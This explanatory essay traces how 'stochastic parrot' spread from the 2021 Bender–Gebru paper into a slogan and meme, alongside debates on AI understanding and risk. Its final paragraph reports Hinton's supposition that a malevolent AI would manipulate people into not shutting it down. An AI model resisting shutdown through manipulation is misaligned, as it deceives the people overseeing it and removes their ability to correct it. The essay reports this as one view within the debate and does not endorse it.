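# "Stochastic parrot": how a phrase from a 2021 paper became a slogan and a meme about AI understanding

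## What the phrase meant in the 2021 paper

"Stochastic parrot" is a critical name for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn by predicting missing or following text. "Stochastic" means random but following a probability distribution, and to parrot is to repeat without understanding. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used the phrase for software that produces fluent text without meaning anything by it. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where her co-author Angelina McMillan-Major was a doctoral student. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, had together led a team on AI ethics at Google. The phrase has since become a slogan for people who deny that large language models (LLMs) understand language, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, applied it to himself and everyone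 else in a 2022 tweet. The paper's meaning was narrower than the slogan's and was based on how language models work.

### Predicting the next word

The simplest language model is a table of counts. Suppose the whole training text is two sentences, "the cat sees the dog" and "the dog sees the bird", and a program notes what comes after each word:

| Word | What follows it |
|---|---|
| the | dog (twice), cat (once), bird (once) |
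| cat | sees (once) |
| sees | the (twice) |
| dog | sees (once), end of sentence (once) |
| bird | end of sentence (once) |

To write a sentence, the program starts with "the", as both training sentences do, and picks each next word at random in proportion to the counts. "Cat" follows "the" with probability 1/4. Only "sees" can follow "cat", and only "the" can follow "sees". The program then picks "bird" with probability 1/4, and the sentence ends. The probability of "the cat sees the bird" is therefore 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. That sentence appears nowhere in the training text, but it is as likely as either training sentence, each of which also has probability 1/16.

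In *Unsafe AI for Education*, an interview published by Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), one of the interviewers objected that the software seems to create something new all the time. Bender replied that the word "stochastic" already covers this: "it's parroting things back, but not verbatim".

Older systems worked from tables, usually looking back over five words or fewer, and one table for English had 1.8 trillion entries. Newer models do not use such tables. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a neural network with 175 billion parameters, numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. Nobody chose what these numbers record. Bender and colleagues thought this changed little, because old and new systems both learn to predict sequences of words, and differ in the size of their training data and in how much of the world they can affect. The later dispute arose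 because a network might get better at predicting text by learning something more than which words go together.

### The octopus

Bender had already given her reason for thinking that a language model could not learn meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), which she wrote in 2020 with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, begins by separating form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants a listener to grasp. The paper represents meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use e to convey, and it defines understanding as working out i from e.

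Listeners work out what a speaker means by combining an expression's conventional meaning, which stays constant from one use to the next, with the situation and a guess about the speaker's state of mind. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the conventional meaning of the words is not enough, and the person has to infer that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

If meaning is the relation between expressions and intents, the argument is that a language model cannot learn it from training text, because the text contains only the expressions.

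Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to send after messages that looked similar. A may well be content with that, but only because A reads meaning into it. Later, a bear attacks A, who has two sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus cannot help. When Bender and Koller tried a similar prompt on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model,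 it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller argue that more eavesdropping would not help, because people keep saying new things that no stock of old replies can cover. They add two plainer cases. In one, a model is trained on all the Java code on the software site GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to run one. In the other, a model is trained on English text and a separate set of photographs without captions, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They concede that these tests are ridiculous and stress the reason, which is that the training data lacks what each test requires. They conclude that a system with only form to learn from "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They exempt systems whose training includes more than form, such as text paired with pictures, or reading tests whose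 labels mark how one passage bears on another.

The Java case turned out to be the weak point in Bender and Koller's argument. Julian Michael, a researcher in the same field, challenged it in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). Public code is full of unit tests, short checks in which a programmer writes down what a function ought to return for a given input. A model that has read as far as "assertEquals(f(x)," must predict the value of f(x), because that is the text that comes next. To predict it well, the model has to work out what the program does. Bender and Koller knew of this objection and answered that a learner could use such tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which would already be a partial link to the world outside the text. Michael replied that the tests are easy to spot from their form, so a good predictor might learn to use them without being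 specially equipped to do so.

Michael then imagines the octopus coming ashore. Suppose it has learned from the messages where every colour word falls on two scales, light to dark and warm to cool, without knowing what light or warm are. After A shows it a few examples, it can immediately use "lavender" correctly. Michael thinks it must have learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender had already agreed, in the online discussion of the paper, that a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could in principle learn a lot from the patterns in text.

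This does not refute the octopus argument, since some contact with things outside language is still necessary, but it takes away much of the argument's practical force. If the missing piece is small, a text predictor may already have most of what it needs, and "no way to learn meaning" becomes a poor guide to what the system will be able to do. Michael did not think this settled the matter. A model that learns from unit tests could confuse what code does with programmers' habits in choosing what to test, and nothing obvious would lead a model that learns from the web to treat true statements differently from commonly repeated ones.

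### The defining passage

The 2021 paper takes up the octopus argument and adds a point about readers. The passage, on pages 616 and 617, opens with a sample in which GPT-3 answers questions about a Russian mercenary group, including a long and orderly biography of its leader. Bender and colleagues write that text like this is seemingly coherent, and they stress the word "seemingly". The passage then makes four claims, some more secure than others.

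*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues that text from a language model has no communicative intent behind it. This follows from how Bender and Koller define meaning. When the table above produces "bird", it is not trying to tell anyone about a bird. Steering a model towards a topic or a style does not change this, and a footnote proposes asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output. Bender put the claim more bluntly in UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021): "It has no idea what it's saying." Better performance alone could hardly refute the claim, because it concerns the kind of system that produces the text.

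"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also claims that the text rests on no model of the world. A world model is an internal representation of how things are, beyond which words tend to follow which. Whether a network contains one is a question about its internals, which the paper did not examine. The paper argues instead that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine has no ability to do so. This is a fair reason to deny intent, but a much weaker reason to deny a world model, which a network might form simply because it helps with prediction. Later experiments have looked for world models inside networks.

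In the same sentence, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also says that the system has no model of the reader's state of mind. People in conversation keep track of what the other person knows and believes, and of what they both take for granted. A model trained on finished text has had no such partner. The stated reason therefore fits this claim better, though it is still an inference from how a network learned to what it contains.

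The last claim is that readers cannot help picturing whoever wrote a text, even a stranger, and use that picture to make sense of the words. They do the same with machine text, but if nobody meant anything by it, the meaning they find is "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language". The paper then defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

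The word "haphazardly" has held up worst. Drawing words according to learned probabilities is not haphazard, even in the toy table, and a page earlier the authors had said that the newer models produce text that seems coherent over whole paragraphs.

### The rest of the paper

This discussion takes up about one of the paper's ten pages, not counting the references. Outside the title and headings, the phrase occurs only twice. The second time is near the end, where "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses speech recognition, which can provide captions for deaf people. It considers how to limit the harms of language models "used as stochastic parrots" while keeping the models for captioning. In this wording, the phrase describes a way of using language models, which is to generate text with nobody behind it.

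Bender recalled in *Unsafe AI for Education* that the authors felt they were "on thin ice" with this part, because in late 2020 most people used language models as components of other systems, not to generate text. In automatic transcription, for instance, one program proposes several word sequences for a recording, and the language model ranks them by how much they resemble ordinary text. The meaning comes from the person who spoke. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had begun to change how people used language models, and the authors were warning about what would happen if using them to generate text became widespread.

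The other nine pages survey existing research and report no new experiments. They start with energy use and financial cost. One estimate put the emissions from a single training procedure, including an automated search for the best network design, at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The authors add that the people harmed by climate change are seldom the people who benefit from English-language software.

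"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" spends longest on training data, arguing that size does not guarantee diversity. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The makers of another large collection threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex. This removed pornography, but also much of what gay and transgender people write for one another. Nobody can check a collection of this size after the fact, a problem the paper calls "documentation debt". It recommends gathering only as much text as a project can afford to document.

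"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warns that research effort may be wasted, since researchers learn little about how to build a system that understands from a model that can "cheat its way through tests" of understanding. It lists harms from misleading fluency, including easily produced extremist propaganda and mistranslation. In one case of mistranslation, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew.

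Most of the paper's criticisms don't depend on the claim that language models understand nothing. A model that understood every word would still use electricity and could still absorb the prejudices of its sources. Only the criticisms about research effort and fluency depend on that claim, and even the mistranslation would have done harm whether or not the system understood the text.

### The dispute at Google

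The paper began in September 2020, when Gebru messaged Bender to ask whether she had written anything on the ethics of the new models, according to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Bender had not, and they decided to write something together. Bender brought in McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from her team. Bender told the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole that the phrase was hers, and he reported this in a mailing-list post, O'Toole (2022), in *Phrase*. The title ends with a parrot emoji, in keeping with the playful titles that linguists of Bender's school like. In the 2025 interview, Bender said that real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives and that the verb "to parrot" would have been a better starting point.

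In late November a Google vice president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru's manager had to read the company's objections aloud to her, under instructions not to hand over the document. She did not know who had made the objections, so she titled her six-page reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". She then offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more open. Otherwise, she would leave after a transition period. She also wrote to an internal list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". On December 2 Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the email to the list as conduct unfit for a manager.

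Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that Dean complained that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that its authors had given Google one day to review it. The draft had 128 references, and Bender said she was open to adding more. Simonite writes that it had already cleared internal review. Dean's explanation persuaded few outside researchers, because gaps in a literature survey normally lead to revisions, and it persuaded even fewer after the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop it, or why. Some employees suspected the motive was to protect search and advertising,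 while others suspected a turf war with rival ethics teams.

In January 2021, Google suspended Mitchell, who had run a script over her work email to collect notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. It fired her on February 19, alleging that she had taken confidential business documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. When the paper appeared in March, it listed its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", which seems to refer to Gebru's reply. According to a note at the end, seven people did the work, and an employer had required some of them to remove their names.

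Mitchell had expected readers to find the paper boring, and an academic who saw the draft thought it "middle of the road". The dispute drew more attention to it. By December 15, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. The draft circulated among researchers, many of whom wondered what the fuss was about. Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, begins with three December 2020 articles about Gebru's exit, published three months before the paper. One of them, the MIT Technology Review article on the draft, gives the title and describes four kinds of risk but never explains what a stochastic parrot is.

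## Altman's tweet and the spread of the meme, 2022 to 2024

The phrase reached a much larger public after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On December 4, Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", according to *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a New York Magazine profile of Bender. The next day he tweeted that ChatGPT had passed a million users (reproduced in Gernsbacher, *ChatGPT In the News*).

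It is unclear whether Altman was replying to anyone, and Weil mentions nobody. Tyson writes in *LLM?*, an introduction to a podcast episode with Bender, that the 2021 paper "prompted" the tweet, but offers no evidence. Altman may have picked up a phrase that people were already using without referring to the paper. On December 5, a commenter on the forum MetaFilter, under the heading *Stack Overflow temporarily bans AI-generated answers* (2022), complained about people building "stochastic parrots" and did not explain the term.

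Altman's tweet joined an argument that was already going on. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* lists a week of articles that called ChatGPT brilliant, dumb, or both. In a note responding to someone else's tweet, an anonymous user of Birdwatch (2022), Twitter's system for adding corrections to tweets, wrote that nobody could rule out that people also "predict the next word". The note is timestamped 00:39 Greenwich time on December 5, which was still the afternoon of December 4 in California.

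### What Altman may have meant

Altman may have been joking and reclaiming an insult, as groups sometimes do. The spelling and the playground comeback "so r u" support this. But critics were aiming the phrase at software like his company's, and people who reclaim an insult usually apply it only to themselves, whereas Altman applied it to everyone. A clearer case of adopting the name is The Stochastic Parrot, the machine-run website that published *Four machines were asked what the universe is* (2026).

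Altman may also have meant it literally, as a claim that human thought is prediction too. He seems to have some sympathy for a related idea. In Sozai's *Sam Altman’s Vision For the Future!*, an undated machine transcript that doesn't separate the speakers, someone who appears to be Altman recalls OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that "prediction is very close to intelligence". The reasoning is that a system that could compress everything about the state of the world into the smallest possible representation, and use it to predict what happens next, would understand the world in a deep way.

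This is a claim about how much prediction can achieve, and it fits the tweet badly. A system that has compressed the state of the world has a world model, which the 2021 paper said language models lack. If Sutskever is right, neither people nor very good language models are stochastic parrots in the paper's sense. The tweet's literal claim also fails for a simpler reason. Altman presumably wanted his readers to get the joke, and that is a communicative intent. A person can choose words out of habit, or even at random, and still mean something by them.

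The tweet is most interesting as an argument against using the label to rule out understanding. If the label fits people, and people understand language, then a language model could fit it and understand language too. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes this argument in earnest and calls the problem "overgeneralization". Human cognition also involves a lot of pattern recognition and statistical learning, yet nobody concludes that people understand nothing. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the basic mechanisms of a complex system, human or machine, do not fix its properties, which also depend heavily on how the processes built from those mechanisms are organised. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is similarly cautious about training. Learning to predict the next word profoundly shapes what a model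 writes, but one cannot infer from this how the model works inside or what it could learn to do.

This is the best case for Altman's comparison, and it is a good answer to the claim that a model cannot understand because it is "just statistics". It is a weaker answer to Bender and Koller, who objected that the training text contains only form. Children also learn statistical patterns, but they do so while people talk to them about things they can see and touch. Bender argued along these lines in July 2022, on a conference panel that Weil describes. Her opponent, the Stanford computational linguist Christopher Manning, replied that children's learning is "self-supervised", like a language model's.

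Manning also rejects the view of meaning behind the octopus argument. He told Weil that it was "a narrow position", and he has proposed that the meaning of a word is a description of the contexts in which it appears. If he is right, text contains meaning, and a system that predicts text well could learn at least some of it. That would be a real argument that models understand, but it depends on Manning's theory of meaning, and the likeness between people and machines adds very little to it.

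The likeness between people and models does not by itself show that models understand anything. A simple table of word counts also predicts the next word, so if sharing this ability with people were enough for understanding, the table would understand English. People both predict words and understand them, which shows only that prediction and understanding can go together. Comparing a particular model to Altman cannot show whether they go together in that model.

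### Bender's reply

Bender told Weil that people say this sort of thing "ridiculously frequently". She said they want so badly to believe that language models are intelligent that they take themselves as the point of reference and "devalue that to match what the language model can do". In the 2025 interview with her and her colleagues, she said Altman's tweet in particular was "minimizing what it is to be human" to lift up the systems so that he could make bigger claims about them.

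Bender discussed the subject at greater length in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’* (2024). She said in the interview that she wrote it partly because of Altman's tweet, but the tweet cannot have started the project, which her page for the paper traces to a lecture in Toronto on July 29, 2022, four months earlier. The paper never mentions Altman. It says that people often asked her, "How do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" and that this question led her to think about dehumanization across AI. If she remembers that correctly, people were making the comparison well before Altman did.

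Bender defines dehumanization as failing to see another person as fully human, acting in a way that expresses this, or being subjected to either. She finds one source of it in the metaphor of the brain as a computer and its reverse, the computer as a brain. Drawing on the researchers Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, she argues that the metaphor understates the mind's complexity and overstates the computer's wisdom. Her harshest example is an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, which argued that because people can form concepts without any one sense, as Deafblind people do, language models might form them too. Bender objects that this defends the machines by likening disabled people to something plainly not human. The analogy is also poor because Deafblind people have touch and the company of other people, while a model trained only on text has neither.

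She refuses to answer the question about herself, and will not have conversations with people who do not accept her humanity as a basic axiom. This is a reasonable reply to a personal insult, but it doesn't address the general question of how much human speech is prediction, which someone can ask without doubting that anybody is human. In a January 2024 Language Log discussion of the phrase, one commenter asked that question. Another answered that many foreign-language exams work this way, since the examiners supply the content and the student only has to "parrot" it in good form.

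Bender did answer a friendlier version in the 2025 interview. One of her interviewers, the philosopher Robert Farrow, had explained next-word prediction to a former professor, who joked that this was "kind of how I do it". Bender replied that people who hear or read a language they know always take in form and meaning together, and immediately start guessing what the speaker was trying to convey, while a language model gets only the form. This is a better reply than the refusal because she grants that people might produce one word after another, and explains what else they are doing that makes them different. But it establishes more about people than about models, because her claim about models relies on the octopus argument, which is in dispute.

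Bender's worry about the effect of such comparisons has some experimental support. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) report five studies of how people respond to robots and other autonomous agents. When participants saw humanlike minds in the machines, their judgment of actual people fell towards their lower judgment of the machines, and they became more willing to mistreat people. The effect weakened when the machines seemed to have only high cognitive ability, and when their contrast with people was more obvious because they could do things no human can. The studies didn't test jokes on Twitter, and they concerned machines that seem human, whereas Altman likened humans to machines. Still, they make it plausible that blurring the line between the two can harm people. The studies have no bearing on Altman's motives, and his commercial interest in making large claims for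 AI is not enough to establish them.

### From a profile to a hoodie

Weil's profile appeared on March 1, 2023, and its headline directly contradicts Altman. Weil writes that technology executives loved the phrase and programmers related to it, which was not the reception Bender had intended. New Savanna's blog post *uncle noam got it wrong in new york* (2023) recommended the profile but called the phrase "rhetorically brilliant, but misleading".

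Bender, Gebru and their co-authors marked the paper's second anniversary that year with an event called Stochastic Parrots Day. The event page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, lists the attendance as "3,300 hundred", evidently meaning 3,300. One participant compiled a reading list of the 137 works that participants mentioned. Mark Riedl, a panellist, designed a Stochastic Parrot hoodie and donated the proceeds to the American Civil Liberties Union, and Ruth Starkman designed stickers. A developer called Spritewrench made a video game based on the paper and sold it on Steam. DAIR's page also notes, under the words "We've gone mainstream", that the actor Stephen Fry had talked about stochastic parrots and mentioned Bender by name.

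The best-known artwork inspired by the phrase is Angie Wang's illustrated New Yorker essay, *Is My Toddler a Stochastic Parrot?*, which Bender's press list dates to November 15, 2023. It was a finalist for a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. Wang asks whether her child's first attempts at speech are like a language model's output. In a passage that DAIR quotes, she answers: "A toddler has a life, and learns language to describe it." She accepts that toddlers may imitate, but unlike a language model, they have a life of their own to talk about. This is close to the octopus argument, and much easier to remember than the formal definition of meaning as a set of pairs (e, i).

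### The word-of-the-year vote

On January 5, 2024, in a New York hotel, the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of 2023. The society is an organisation of linguists, lexicographers and others who study English in North America, and its definition of a "word" includes phrases. It had received so many AI terms that it created a category for them, as one of the organisers explained in Planet Word's *Choosing the 2023 Word of the Year*. The results come from the press release of the American Dialect Society (2024):

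| Nominee | First ballot | Runoff |
|---|---|---|
| stochastic parrot | 106 | 147 |
| ChatGPT | 111 | 130 |
| prompt engineer | 40 | |
| hallucination | 10 | |
| LLM | 6 | |

"ChatGPT" led on the first ballot, but "stochastic parrot" gained 41 votes in the runoff while "ChatGPT" gained 19. "Stochastic parrot" was also a candidate for overall word of the year, with 37 votes on the first ballot and 52 on the second. "Enshittification", which means the worsening of online platforms, eventually won.

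The result is good evidence that the phrase had caught on among people who study words. It is much weaker evidence that the phrase had reached the wider public or that it is accurate. Most of the voters came from Bender's field or related ones, and Bender attended and spoke about her coinage. The voters also seem to have been skeptical of AI, since 60 people chose "artificial intelligence" as euphemism of the year.

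### From description to insult

The society defined a stochastic parrot as a "large language model that can generate plausible synthetic text without having any understanding". The 2021 paper had also applied the phrase to a way of using the software, but by 2024 it was a name for the software itself, and it implied that the software had no understanding. Bender sometimes uses it this way too. In her paper on dehumanization, she worries about computer scientists who proclaim a problem solved "on the strength of their stochastic parrots".

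The paper had over 8,000 citations by the time of the 2025 interview, but people who used the phrase often didn't know where it came from. Ben Zimmer, who chaired the society's new-words committee, wrote about this in a Wall Street Journal column that Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* quotes at length. Bender told Zimmer that people often credited the term to other researchers, who were men.

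Zimmer describes "stochastic parrot" as a phrase of AI skeptics, and they can easily use it as a put-down. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson went through the groups who were angry about OpenAI's models. One group complained that the company was hyping something that was "merely" a stochastic parrot, "a glorified autocomplete". Bender denies that the phrase insults language models, since it only describes them. She attributes the offence to people who have anthropomorphized the machines, and perhaps identified with them. That explains some of the reaction, but "parrot" has for centuries been a rude word for a person who repeats things without understanding them, so people can hear the phrase as dismissive without identifying with a chatbot.

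Bender said in the 2025 interview that people then "turn around and use it as an insult against other people". Applied to a person, the phrase means someone with no thoughts of their own, and she agrees that this use is insulting. Altman's tweet is a mild case because he included himself. The question that people kept asking Bender is less mild, and it was still on her slides for a lecture in February 2026. The joke has since been made into a website, *stochastic-parrot*, which downloads all of a Bluesky user's posts, trains a tiny language model on them, and gives the result a "parrot score". The site warns that the parrot's words are noise drawn from word statistics, "not something the account said".

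The parrot emoji has a shorter record, which began with the title of the 2021 paper, as reproduced on DAIR's page. By October 2026 the emoji could stand for the phrase without any words, as in the title of Salvaggio's (2026) close reading of the paper, *🎯🦜*. In the 2025 interview, Bender connected the playfulness of the original title with "ridicule as praxis", her podcast co-host Alex Hanna's idea that one of the most effective ways to fight something harmful is to show what is funny about it. These examples all come from the paper's authors and people discussing their work. Clear examples from AI companies, or from people who warn of an AI catastrophe, are harder to find, and Altman's tweet, as Weil quotes it, has no emoji.

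## The quarrel with AI-risk voices from 2023

The parrot emoji appears in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a famous open letter from people who warn of an AI catastrophe, only because the letter cites the 2021 paper by its full title. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, and is dated March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories would not. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early, and the number of signatures has since passed 31,000.

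### The pause letter and the authors' answer

The letter opens by claiming that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and a footnote cites twelve works as evidence. The list is alphabetical, so "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes first, just above Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The dangers in the letter range from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The institute wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. It also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, and liability for harm that AI causes.

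Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged" on Twitter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and Mitchell complained that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". This is a poor defence because Bender and Mitchell objected partly to the sentence itself, which is about machines that rival human intelligence, when they had warned about models that understood nothing.

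The paper's four listed authors responded on March 31 in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarking, which they said they had proposed in 2021. But as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports, they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They also objected to talk of "powerful digital minds". They blamed longtermism, a moral view that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future, and said it ignored harms already happening. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their list of these harms, including exploited workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

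They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, to make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and to answer for what their products put out. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, quotes their objection to a race in which "our only choice is how fast to run". They saw the race as a series of decisions made for profit, which regulation could change. On that view, a pause wouldn't fix the problem, since companies could return to the same practices six months later.

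The Future of Life Institute replied the same day in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). It said that present harms were also deeply concerning, and that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". It answered the charge of hype by saying that it might be wrong about how soon machines would match people at almost any task, but that nobody knew the upper limit of these systems' abilities. Mitchell had also asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and the institute suggested measuring the computation used in training.

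The two sides' demands overlapped a good deal. Both wanted labels on synthetic media and liability for companies whose systems cause harm. The institute is right that a government can regulate present harms and prepare for later ones. The authors worried that attention is limited and that talk of catastrophe draws it away from present harms. Whether it does is an empirical question, and neither side offered much evidence.

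The pause never happened. In July 2026, staff from several rival AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "pace" development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of those who signed "don't want a pause".

### Two camps

People already saw two camps before the letter. In his February 2023 post, Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, called them "ethics" and "alignment". The ethics camp worried about bias, misinformation and corporate greed, the alignment camp about the destruction of all life on earth, and he thought they generally despised each other. The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist* recounts that years earlier, before she joined Google, Gebru wrote on Facebook that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about groupthink and arrogance among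 the people building AI.

Aaronson noticed that both camps concluded that companies should stop expanding these systems or withdraw them from the public. He understood why people feared GPT if they thought it worked too well. He found it harder to see how an unimpressive, defective product could also be terrifying. He suspected that the experts who held this view had contempt for ordinary users, whom they expected to be fooled.

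This is less puzzling than he suggests, because defective products are often dangerous, especially when they seem to work. The argument also doesn't require contempt for users, since "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" held that all readers, including experts, imagine a person behind a text. Nor do people have to be fooled themselves to be harmed, as with the Palestinian man whom police arrested over a mistranslated "good morning".

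On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Altman, who six months earlier had called himself a stochastic parrot. Bender replied on Twitter that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft and wasted energy. She said people should "make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask", a reference to the cartoon in which the monster usually turns out to be a man in a costume.

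Goudarzi (2023), who quotes this reply, asks why companies release and keep improving a technology that frightens them so much. This is a good question for Altman, but it applies less well to Hinton, who had left Google, or to the many academics who signed. A warning can also be correct even if it is good for business.

### Hinton's argument

In CBS News' *“Godfather of Artificial Intelligence” Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), Hinton responds to people who call language models mere predictors. He agrees that the models are just trying to predict the next word, but says that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences". He then gives GPT-4 a riddle of his own, in which the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 answers that he should repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones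 alone. It adds that painting the yellow ones would waste resources and that the colours might not match, which Hinton had not thought of.

The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that good prediction implies understanding. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), he describes research meetings where someone presents a problem, it reminds him of another one, and he says something that is often useful without having thought hard. Now and then he has to stop and reason, which feels as different to him as running does from jogging. If a person can give good answers by association, good answers from a machine do not prove that it understands.

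Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter replied in the comments that Gelman's quick associations draw on years of careful reasoning. Carpenter also pointed out that a chatbot couldn't use pronouns sensibly without keeping track of who did what to whom.

Hinton's argument, like Michael's point about unit tests, is still a good reason to think that training rewards a predictor for working out what a text is about. But it doesn't show that a particular model has done so, and a single riddle is weak evidence, even one that Hinton made up himself.

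Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting all the text on the internet can be harder than being as intelligent as the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that sees the product first has to find them, which is far harder. So predicting human text does not by itself limit a model to human ability, although the model may not master such a hard task.

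In February 2026, Scott Alexander, another writer on AI risk, challenged the slogan itself in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He calls the emphasis on prediction "a confusion of levels". He argues that at the level where an AI predicts the next piece of text, a person also predicts what their senses will deliver next, and that at levels where this describes a person poorly, it describes the AI poorly too. Like Altman's joke, his argument removes a bad reason for denying that models understand, but doesn't show that they do.

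### Understanding and danger

Whether a model understands and whether it is dangerous are separate questions, and people have given every combination of answers. Hinton links the two, telling his interviewer that "because they understand, we need to think hard" about what happens next. People who use the word "parrot" to dismiss the danger also link them, reasoning that models are not dangerous because they do not understand.

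Hinton thinks that the models understand and that they might take over. Wright (2026) reports that he still sees a real prospect of catastrophe, even extinction. Bender and her co-authors think that the models understand nothing but are dangerous anyway. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, holds his own version of this view. When Hinton said that humanity does not know what it is doing, Marcus wrote in reply that he tended to agree (reproduced in Downes, *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*).

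Aaronson came closest to the view that the models were intelligent but that there was no reason yet to stop building them. He described GPT as an alien with "eerie flashes of brilliance" and said that its worst harms so far were things like cheating on term papers. He meant this judgment to be provisional, and he left open whether such a system could ever feel anything.

People who think the models understand nothing and are also harmless are harder to find, because few deny that chatbots can do some damage. A commenter on Goudarzi's article who had trained neural networks for years came close to this view. The commenter wrote that the networks' results were mostly spurious and that the risk of extinction was therefore low, "unless people believe" them, which is a large exception because people believe chatbots every day.

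More generally, a program can be dangerous without understanding anything, which is another reason the inference "it is only a parrot, so it cannot be a threat" fails. Hardly anyone would say that a program for designing medicines understands what it is doing, but according to the institute's FAQ, researchers showed in 2022 that one such program could generate biochemical weapons. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the pause letter cited, told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen threats such as nuclear war.

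The inference is stronger against the fear of a takeover. When his interviewer suggested turning a malevolent system off, Hinton replied that the system would talk people out of doing so, having learned manipulation from novels and from Machiavelli. A system with no model of the world or of other people would presumably be bad at this. But that argument depends on what the system can do. A lack of communicative intent, the 2021 paper's most secure claim, does not imply a lack of ability, since a chess program can win without meaning anything by its moves.
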